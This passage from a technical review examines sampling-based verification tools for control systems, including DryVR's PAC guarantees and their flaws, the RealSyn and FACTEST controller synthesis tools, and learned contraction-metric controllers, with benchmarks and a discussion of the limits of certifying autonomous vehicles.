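Under the second rule, if a cycle of modes always ends inside its own starting set, a proof for one cycle holds for any number of them, because repeating the cycle reaches no new states. In the powertrain example, the engine goes from power mode to normal mode after 5 to 10 seconds, and back to power mode after another 10 to 15. DryVR estimated the air-fuel ratio at 14.68 to 14.71 at the start of the cycle and 14.69 to 14.70 at the end. The other variables also ended within their starting ranges. As a check, Fan and colleagues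 ran DryVR on two cycles in a row, and it again returned "safe" without splitting.

The cycle rule removes the time limit, but it makes an error in the learned bound more serious. If the bound misses an escape from the safe set that has an independent 1 per cent chance of happening in each cycle, an escape is more likely than not within 69 cycles.

### What the samples guarantee

Fan and colleagues proved that DryVR's answers are sound if every learned bound is a true discrepancy function. To support that condition, they offer a PAC guarantee. If the algorithm draws

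$$k\ge\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta$$

random points, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned line fails on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of all points. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the formula gives 461 points.

The proof supposes that a line fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the points. The probability that $k$ independent samples all miss the failing region is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is at most $\delta$. This reasoning is correct for a line fixed before the samples are drawn, but DryVR fits its line to the samples so that none lie above it. The absence of failures among those samples is therefore much weaker evidence than the proof assumes. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) warns, in a different setting, that a bound for one fixed choice does not automatically hold for a choice that depends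 on the data.

A correct count has to allow for the two unknowns, $K$ and $\gamma$. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out the count for scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. If a convex problem has $d$ unknowns and $N$ independent samples, the probability that its solution violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the constraints is at most

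$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With two unknowns and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this falls below 0.01 at $N=662$. With 461 samples it is 0.055, so the confidence is 94.5 per cent instead of 99. The PAC theory that Fan and colleagues cite covers lines chosen from data, but it requires more samples than their shortened proof implies.

The points aren't independent, so taking two hundred extra samples isn't an easy fix. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, which at 100 time points per pair give 19,000 points, far more than 662, but all of them come from only 20 starting states. If 1 per cent of starting states lead to unusual behaviour, such as a skid, the probability that 20 random runs all miss it is $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82.

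Using each run in only one pair and treating each pair as a single sample restores independence. The Campi–Garatti formula then applies, but it requires 662 pairs, or 1,324 runs. DryVR's experiments used a few dozen at most.

Even then, the guarantee would be about random pairs of runs, while a reachtube depends on the bound holding between the run at the centre of a ball and every other run in it. The 1 per cent of pairs that violate the bound could include every pair that contains the central run. In *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the related criticism that the DryVR paper doesn't quantify how well the system satisfies its safety requirement when the learned bound isn't valid.

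### Repairs

Xue and colleagues proposed using scenario optimisation to learn a simple formula for the system's output and an interval around it. With a chosen confidence, the output stays within the interval for all but a small share of starting states and times. They assumed noise-free measurements, and the unlikely exceptions can still be dangerous.

Another repair is to keep DryVR's tubes and test them on fresh runs. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, called the holdout method, for its simplicity and sharp bounds. The simple argument in the DryVR paper becomes valid because the tube is fixed before the new runs are drawn. If 459 independent runs all stay inside the tube, one can be 99 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of runs leave it. If one run leaves, the same claim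 requires 662 runs in total.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, tested the holdout method on an oscillator with chaotic behaviour, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of error. On average, the method bounded the share outside the computed set at 2.26 per cent with 1,500 fresh samples and 0.73 per cent with 15,000. They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for learning the set and its guarantee together.

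DryVR's 1,000 test runs could have supported a guarantee of this kind. If they were grouped into 500 separate pairs and no pair violated the bound, they would show with 99 per cent confidence that the bound fails for at most 0.92 per cent of pairs. Fan and colleagues instead reported the share of correct points, which doesn't show how many runs were involved in the failures.

Splitting the starting set also helps in practice, since DryVR simulates new runs and learns a new bound for each smaller set. But each additional bound adds a chance of error. If 20 bounds each have a 1 per cent chance of failing their guarantee, the confidence that all 20 meet it could be as low as 80 per cent. To keep that combined confidence at 99 per cent, testing each bound on fresh samples would take 757 samples per bound instead of 459.

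DryVR can also divide the time spent in a mode into intervals and learn a separate growth rate for each. It makes each interval as long as possible while keeping every rate below 2, because higher rates made the tubes too wide. Using separate rates gave a more precise tube for the powertrain and made little difference elsewhere, but it doesn't make the bound more certain. With five intervals there are six unknowns, and the Campi–Garatti formula then requires about 1,300 samples, even if the intervals are fixed in advance.

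Fresh runs can also establish a probabilistic safety claim without a tube. If 459 random runs through the transition graph are all safe, one can be 99 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of runs are unsafe. DryVR adds a claim about the starting states between the samples, assuming that neighbouring runs separate no faster than the fitted exponential. That assumption is plausible for a smoothly braking car, but less so for a simulator with look-up tables or hidden switches, where a narrow band of starting states may behave quite differently.

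*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a band matters. A computed set can contain almost all the probability and still miss a thin, distant region where a collision could happen. Including every region to within a distance $r$ can take a number of runs proportional to $(e^{LT}R/r)^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $R$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. With $LT=1$, $r=R/10$ and 99 per cent confidence, the paper's lower bound is about 360 runs for two variables and 67,000 for four.

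This lower bound is for methods given only the end states of random runs, so it does not apply directly to DryVR, which also has their starting states. The accompanying experiments with a simulated robot arm show how quickly the number of runs needed can grow in practice. The fitted error rates imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many random runs with four variables, and about 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting states adaptively reduces these factors to about 7 and 23.

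Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues argue that any method that turns a probabilistic bound into a certain one needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables, as well as extra assumptions about the dynamics.

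## Designing controllers, and the work that followed

The procedures described so far check an existing controller. *Controller Synthesis Made Real* (Fan, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) presents RealSyn, a tool that builds a controller to meet a reach-avoid specification. The user supplies the starting set, the goal, the obstacles, the limits on the control input and the number of time steps. If RealSyn finishes, its controller is correct by construction and needs no separate verification.

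RealSyn works on linear systems in discrete time,

$$x[t+1]=Ax[t]+Bu[t]+d[t],$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, $u$ is the control input and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, whose maximum size is known.

### Fix the tracking first, then plan the route

The controller has two parts. An open-loop controller is a list of inputs $u_{\text{ref}}$, chosen in advance, that would take the undisturbed system along a reference run $x_{\text{ref}}$. A tracking controller then corrects deviations from that run, so the total input is

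$$u[t]=u_{\text{ref}}[t]+K(x[t]-x_{\text{ref}}[t]).$$

Let $e$ be the tracking error, $x-x_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting the reference run from the actual run gives

$$e[t+1]=(A+BK)\,e[t]+d[t].$$

The planned inputs cancel out, so the error depends on $K$, the starting error and the disturbances, but not on the route. RealSyn can therefore choose $K$ first, using the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook method that balances keeping errors small against keeping inputs small.

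It then looks for the ellipsoidal measure of distance in which $A+BK$ shrinks errors the most. If each step multiplies the error by at most $\sqrt\alpha$ and each disturbance adds at most $\delta$, an initial error of $r_0$ is at most

$$r_t=\alpha^{t/2}r_0+\delta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha^{i/2}$$

after $t$ steps. This is a discrepancy function with an extra term for the disturbances. RealSyn enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by this amount, and only the reference run has to meet the stricter requirements.

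For example, suppose a cart moves along a line with $x[t+1]=x[t]+u[t]+d[t]$. It starts within 0.4 of position 0, the disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the input must be between −2 and 2. After three steps it must be between 5 and 6, and it must never be between 2 and 3. If the tracking controller cancels half the error at every step, this plan works:

| Step | Largest error | Positions the reference must avoid | Limit on planned input | Reference position | Planned input |
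|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 to 3.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 3.3 | 1.85 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 1.875 | 3.45 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 1.775 to 3.225 | – | 5.3 | – |

The planned input has to stay below 2 because tracking uses part of the input range. The cart ends between 5.075 and 5.525, inside the goal.

The example also shows a weakness of discrete time. The cart is at about 1.6 after one step and 3.45 after two, so a real cart would drive through the obstacle between those positions. RealSyn would still accept the plan, because the specification applies only at the time steps. A designer has to use short steps or add a margin for the motion between steps.

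### How the solver finds a plan

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, finds the planned inputs. The direct formula requires inputs for which all states around the reference avoid the obstacles, and solvers are slow at handling "for all" over real numbers. Fan and colleagues instead put a box around each ellipsoid and use a simpler test. A box misses an obstacle if all its corners lie beyond one of the obstacle's faces. The formula then contains only linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

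The outer loop resembles the verification loop. The solver looks for a starting state that no plan covers yet, a ball of at least a minimum radius around it, and a plan that works for the whole ball. If it finds them, RealSyn marks the ball as covered. If it fails, RealSyn halves the minimum radius. RealSyn produces a collection of plans, each with the set of starting states it works for.

Choosing $K$ and the plan together would be much harder because the unknown $K$ would be multiplied by itself at every step, giving polynomials whose degree grows with the number of steps. RealSyn chooses them separately, but because it ignores the obstacles when choosing $K$, it can miss a solution that needs a different $K$.

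Any controller that RealSyn returns is correct under bounded disturbances, but the proof that it eventually finds one assumes no disturbances. Using smaller balls of starting states doesn't reduce the effect of disturbances, which in the cart example can push the cart 0.175 off the reference by step 3 even if it starts exactly on it. The proof also assumes a strict form of robustness, in which every plan that works for one starting state must, with tracking, work for all starting states within some fixed distance. A plan that ends exactly on the edge of the goal usually fails this test. If no controller exists, RealSyn may keep halving the balls' radius forever.

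### Benchmarks

Fan and colleagues tried RealSyn on 24 problems with 10 to 20 time steps each, on a laptop, with three different solvers and a limit of one hour. These are some of the harder ones:

| Problem | State variables | Z3 | CVC4 | Yices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing an apartment | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 320 s |
| Car overtaking another | 4 | 53 s | 96 s | 8.5 s |
| Two cars, shared goal | 8 | 60 s | 2,668 s | 4.1 s |
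| Three cars, shared goal | 12 | 733 s | 482 s | 742 s |
| Ten-car platoon | 20 | 459 s | 21 s | 7.7 s |
| Helicopter | 28 | over 1 h | 651 s | over 1 h |
| Building | 48 | 1,936 s | over 1 h | 552 s |
| "Pde" model | 84 | over 1 h | 8.5 s | 8.9 s |

The 84-variable system, the helicopter and the building each only have to stay inside a safe rectangle, which makes the 84-variable result less impressive than it looks. The apartment robot has just four variables but has to find its way around obstacles, and two of the three solvers failed on it. The arrangement of the obstacles and the choice of solver can matter more than the number of variables.

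ACM writes that RealSyn outperforms existing tools, but the direct comparison was with one tool, TuLiP, which divides the state space into cells and solves a game on them. TuLiP wrongly reported that a two-variable robot problem had no solution, and gave no answer within an hour on a four-variable one. Its developers confirmed that problems with four variables typically take hours. However, TuLiP handles more general specifications. In the journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Linear System With Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty of cell-based methods to the explosion in the number of states. With ten intervals per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells and twelve give a trillion.

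The other comparisons used published times. A method that designs both parts together had taken 5 minutes on a four-car platoon, while RealSyn took under 0.4 seconds whichever solver it used. RealSyn was also generally faster than an earlier method on eleven small control problems, but that method accounted for rounding errors in a digital controller, which RealSyn does not.

### Nonlinear vehicles

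When the equations are nonlinear, the planned inputs no longer cancel out, so the tracking error can depend on the route. In 2020, Fan and her Illinois colleagues dealt with this in a tool called FACTEST by restricting the reference trajectory to straight segments at constant speed.

FACTEST uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of tracking error that never increases along a segment. At a corner, the reference heading jumps but its position doesn't. The heading's contribution to the measure has a known maximum, so each corner adds at most a fixed amount. For a standard car model that starts within $\ell$ of the reference position, the position error on segment $i$ is at most

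$$\sqrt{\ell^2+4i/k},$$

where $k$ is a setting of the tracking controller. With $\ell=0.5$ and $k=100$, the bound is 0.54 on the first segment and 0.81 on the tenth. An SMT solver can then place the corners among suitably enlarged obstacles. It works only with positions in two or three dimensions, however many variables the vehicle has.

FACTEST usually found plans in under a second, for vehicles with three to six state variables and up to 22 obstacles. On one car problem it took 1.5 seconds, compared with published times of 513 seconds for SCOTS and 14,044 for Pessoa, two cell-based tools. But an engineer first has to supply a tracking controller and its Lyapunov function, which the other tools don't need. Unlike RealSyn, FACTEST also doesn't ensure that the inputs stay within the vehicle's limits.

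### Learning a controller and its certificate together

Fan's later work uses neural networks to find the tracking controller that FACTEST leaves to the engineer. In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) train the controller together with a certificate that actual runs converge to the reference. The certificate is a contraction metric $M(x)$, a way of measuring distance that can vary from state to state. The method assumes that the system's equations are known, and it works for nonlinear systems in which the input enters linearly, $\dot x=f(x)+B(x)u+d$.

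Two networks learn the controller and the inverse of the metric. The training data are 130,000 random combinations of an actual state, a reference state and a reference input. At each of them, training penalises violations of

$$\dot M+(A+BK)^TM+M(A+BK)+2\lambda M\prec0,$$

where $A$ describes how the system responds to a small change of state, $K$ describes how the controller responds, and $\prec0$ means that all eigenvalues are negative. The condition concerns one moment at a time, so training needs no simulated runs. Penalising this condition alone worked badly, and only about 1 per cent of points satisfied it. With two further conditions from control theory to guide the training, the share approached 100 per cent.

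This is nearly the inequality that the locally optimal reachability algorithm solves. There, the system was fixed and the algorithm looked for the $M$ with the lowest growth rate $\gamma$. Here, the controller can change too, the target is a negative rate, $\gamma=-2\lambda$, and the extra term $\dot M$ appears because the metric varies along the run. If the inequality holds everywhere and $M$'s eigenvalues lie between $\underline m$ and $\overline m$, then without disturbances

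$$\|x(t)-x^*(t)\|\le\sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}\;e^{-\lambda t}\,\|x(0)-x^*(0)\|,$$

where $x^*$ is the reference run. This is again a discrepancy function, and a planner can use it to enlarge obstacles, as RealSyn does. Disturbances of size up to $\epsilon$ add at most $\sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}\,\epsilon/\lambda$. Training aims for eigenvalues between 0.1 and 10, which makes the square root 10 at worst. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the lasting error could then be as large as 0.2.

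### What the checks prove

Low training loss doesn't prove that the inequality holds between the sampled points. Sun and colleagues offer two checks after training.

The first evaluates the inequality on a grid. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and is below $-L\tau$ at every point of a grid with spacing $\tau$, it is negative everywhere. The proof uses the same fact about eigenvalues as ComputeLDF, citing Fan and Mitra's 2015 paper. For a simple car model, $L$ was 616.8, so if the largest eigenvalue were −1 at every grid point, the spacing would have to be below 0.0016 to show that the inequality holds everywhere.

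Sun and colleagues report that the car passed this check, but with a simpler controller than in their main experiments and a convergence rate of 0.1. The check covered tracking errors of at most 0.1 in each variable, while the performance tests started with errors of up to 1. Even this check is not quite a proof, because one of the constants behind $L$ was the largest value found at 10,000 random points, and the true maximum may be higher.

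The second check runs the finished controller on new random cases and ranks the tracking errors. With 100 independent runs, the error on the next run drawn the same way has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 96th smallest. (The paper's formula gives 95 per cent, apparently a misprint.) Fixing the controller before drawing the test runs avoids the flaw in DryVR's shortened proof. But a 5 per cent chance is high if exceeding the bound could mean a crash, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes at least 999 runs.

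The controllers performed well in simulation. This table gives the total tracking error relative to the starting error, at the 95th percentile of test runs, for the first four systems (lower is better).

| System | Learned with certificate | Sum-of-squares | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| Quadrotor | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
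| Drone near the ground | 0.588 | not applicable | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 0.704 | not applicable | failed | 1.408 |
| Simple car | 0.290 | not tested | 0.509 | 0.275 |

Sum-of-squares methods, which search for polynomial certificates, can't handle the third system because its model of the airflow near the ground is a neural network. Model predictive control, which replans at every step, took 2 to 3.5 seconds per step on the systems it could handle, while the learned controllers took less than half a millisecond. On the simple car, plain reinforcement learning did slightly better.

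Contraction metrics are one of three kinds of learned certificate in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a 2022 survey. The others are Lyapunov functions, which show stability, and barrier functions, which show that a system stays inside a safe set. In one of the survey's examples, a controller followed a route it had not seen in training, and its distance from the route under the learned metric fell exponentially. This is a test result for one route, and the network's design guarantees only that the metric is symmetric. A valid metric must also give a positive distance between any two different states.

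In MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), Fan says of the MIT group, "we give every machine learning algorithm a proof", and presents such proofs as a way to understand why a system makes its decisions. The 2020 method doesn't go that far, because even a fully checked contraction metric would prove only that the controlled system converges. It wouldn't explain why the network chose a particular input. By 2023 the group had moved on to fleets, and MIT reports control policies with safety guarantees for more than 1,000 aerial vehicles, each making its own decisions.

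### Tools and theses from Illinois

Other researchers at Illinois reused DryVR more directly. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps DryVR's division between known decision rules and simulated motion, but lets users write the rules in ordinary Python. Each vehicle or other agent has its own rules and senses the others as it moves around a map. DryVR's users had to draw one transition graph for the whole system, which quickly becomes impractical as agents are added.

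A later paper, *Verse* (2026), describes DryVR's discrepancy bounds as one of several interchangeable ways to compute reachable sets. Verse's new contribution is a layer above these methods that combines the agents' rules, the map and the sensors into one hybrid system. When Verse uses DryVR, a "safe" answer still depends on a bound learned from samples. The paper attributes the looseness of Verse's reachable sets to the underlying methods' use of boxes to represent them.

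NeuReach, another of the plug-in methods, comes from Dawei Sun's work with Mitra. Sun's dissertation, *Certifiable synthesis and analysis for autonomy* (2023), describes it as a tool that automatically constructs a "reachability function" for a black-box system. The dissertation also combines the contraction-based tracking controller with a planner for requirements that involve timing. RealSyn splits the problem the same way, but uses a linear controller instead of a learned one. Sun tested some of the methods on a real quadcopter, which followed a set path and landed safely.

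According to ACM, Fan's sensitivity analysis technique received a patent, and a start-up based at the university formed to commercialise it. ACM doesn't name the patent or the company. It also says that DryVR has had dozens of applications, including driver assistance, neural-network controllers and medical devices.

### How far the methods reach

In a 2025 review, Dang thinks the book provides strong evidence that it is increasingly unwarranted to regard formal verification as strong in theory but of limited practical relevance, as critics long have. Dang praises the methods for scaling without losing rigour, and calls the book a blueprint for bringing machine learning into verification.

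The engine proofs and the RealSyn benchmarks support part of that judgement, because the methods handled problems that other tools could not. But "scale" has a limited meaning here, since RealSyn's largest systems had the simplest requirements. Dang also doesn't mention that RealSyn's termination proof excludes disturbances.

In an interview with Roehrs (2020), *CSL alum ChuChu Fan wins PhD Thesis Award*, Mitra said he would like Fan to move the certification of critical systems towards rigorous algorithms. Three years later, Sun wrote that certification standards were well established in aircraft manufacturing, but that certifiability "remains a distant goal" for systems in complex environments, such as autonomous vehicles.

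One obstacle is that methods for learning certificates typically assume precisely known dynamics, and their performance can degrade when the model is wrong, as *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) points out. A designer can treat the model's error as a disturbance, but the guarantee then requires a reliable upper bound on that error. Finding this bound for a real vehicle, on roads with varying friction and slope, is itself a verification problem.

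Perception is even harder. Hsieh (2023) calculates in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, another dissertation from Mitra's group, that a 224-by-224-pixel colour image can take about $10^{362{,}000}$ different values. That space is far too large to cover with balls. It is also hard to state mathematically what a lane detector should do, because lane markings look different in different light and on different road surfaces.

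Hsieh cites DryVR's split between known and black-box parts as an inspiration, but divides the system differently, treating the camera and the neural network as a single component. That component outputs a few numbers, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so the correct values are well defined. Hsieh looks for limits on the errors in these numbers that are strict enough to prove the whole system safe, then uses simulations to estimate how often the real component stays within them. The case studies include a lane-keeping car, a robot that follows rows of corn and a formation of drones. In each, the proof covers the system with idealised perception, and the evidence that real perception behaves that way is statistical.
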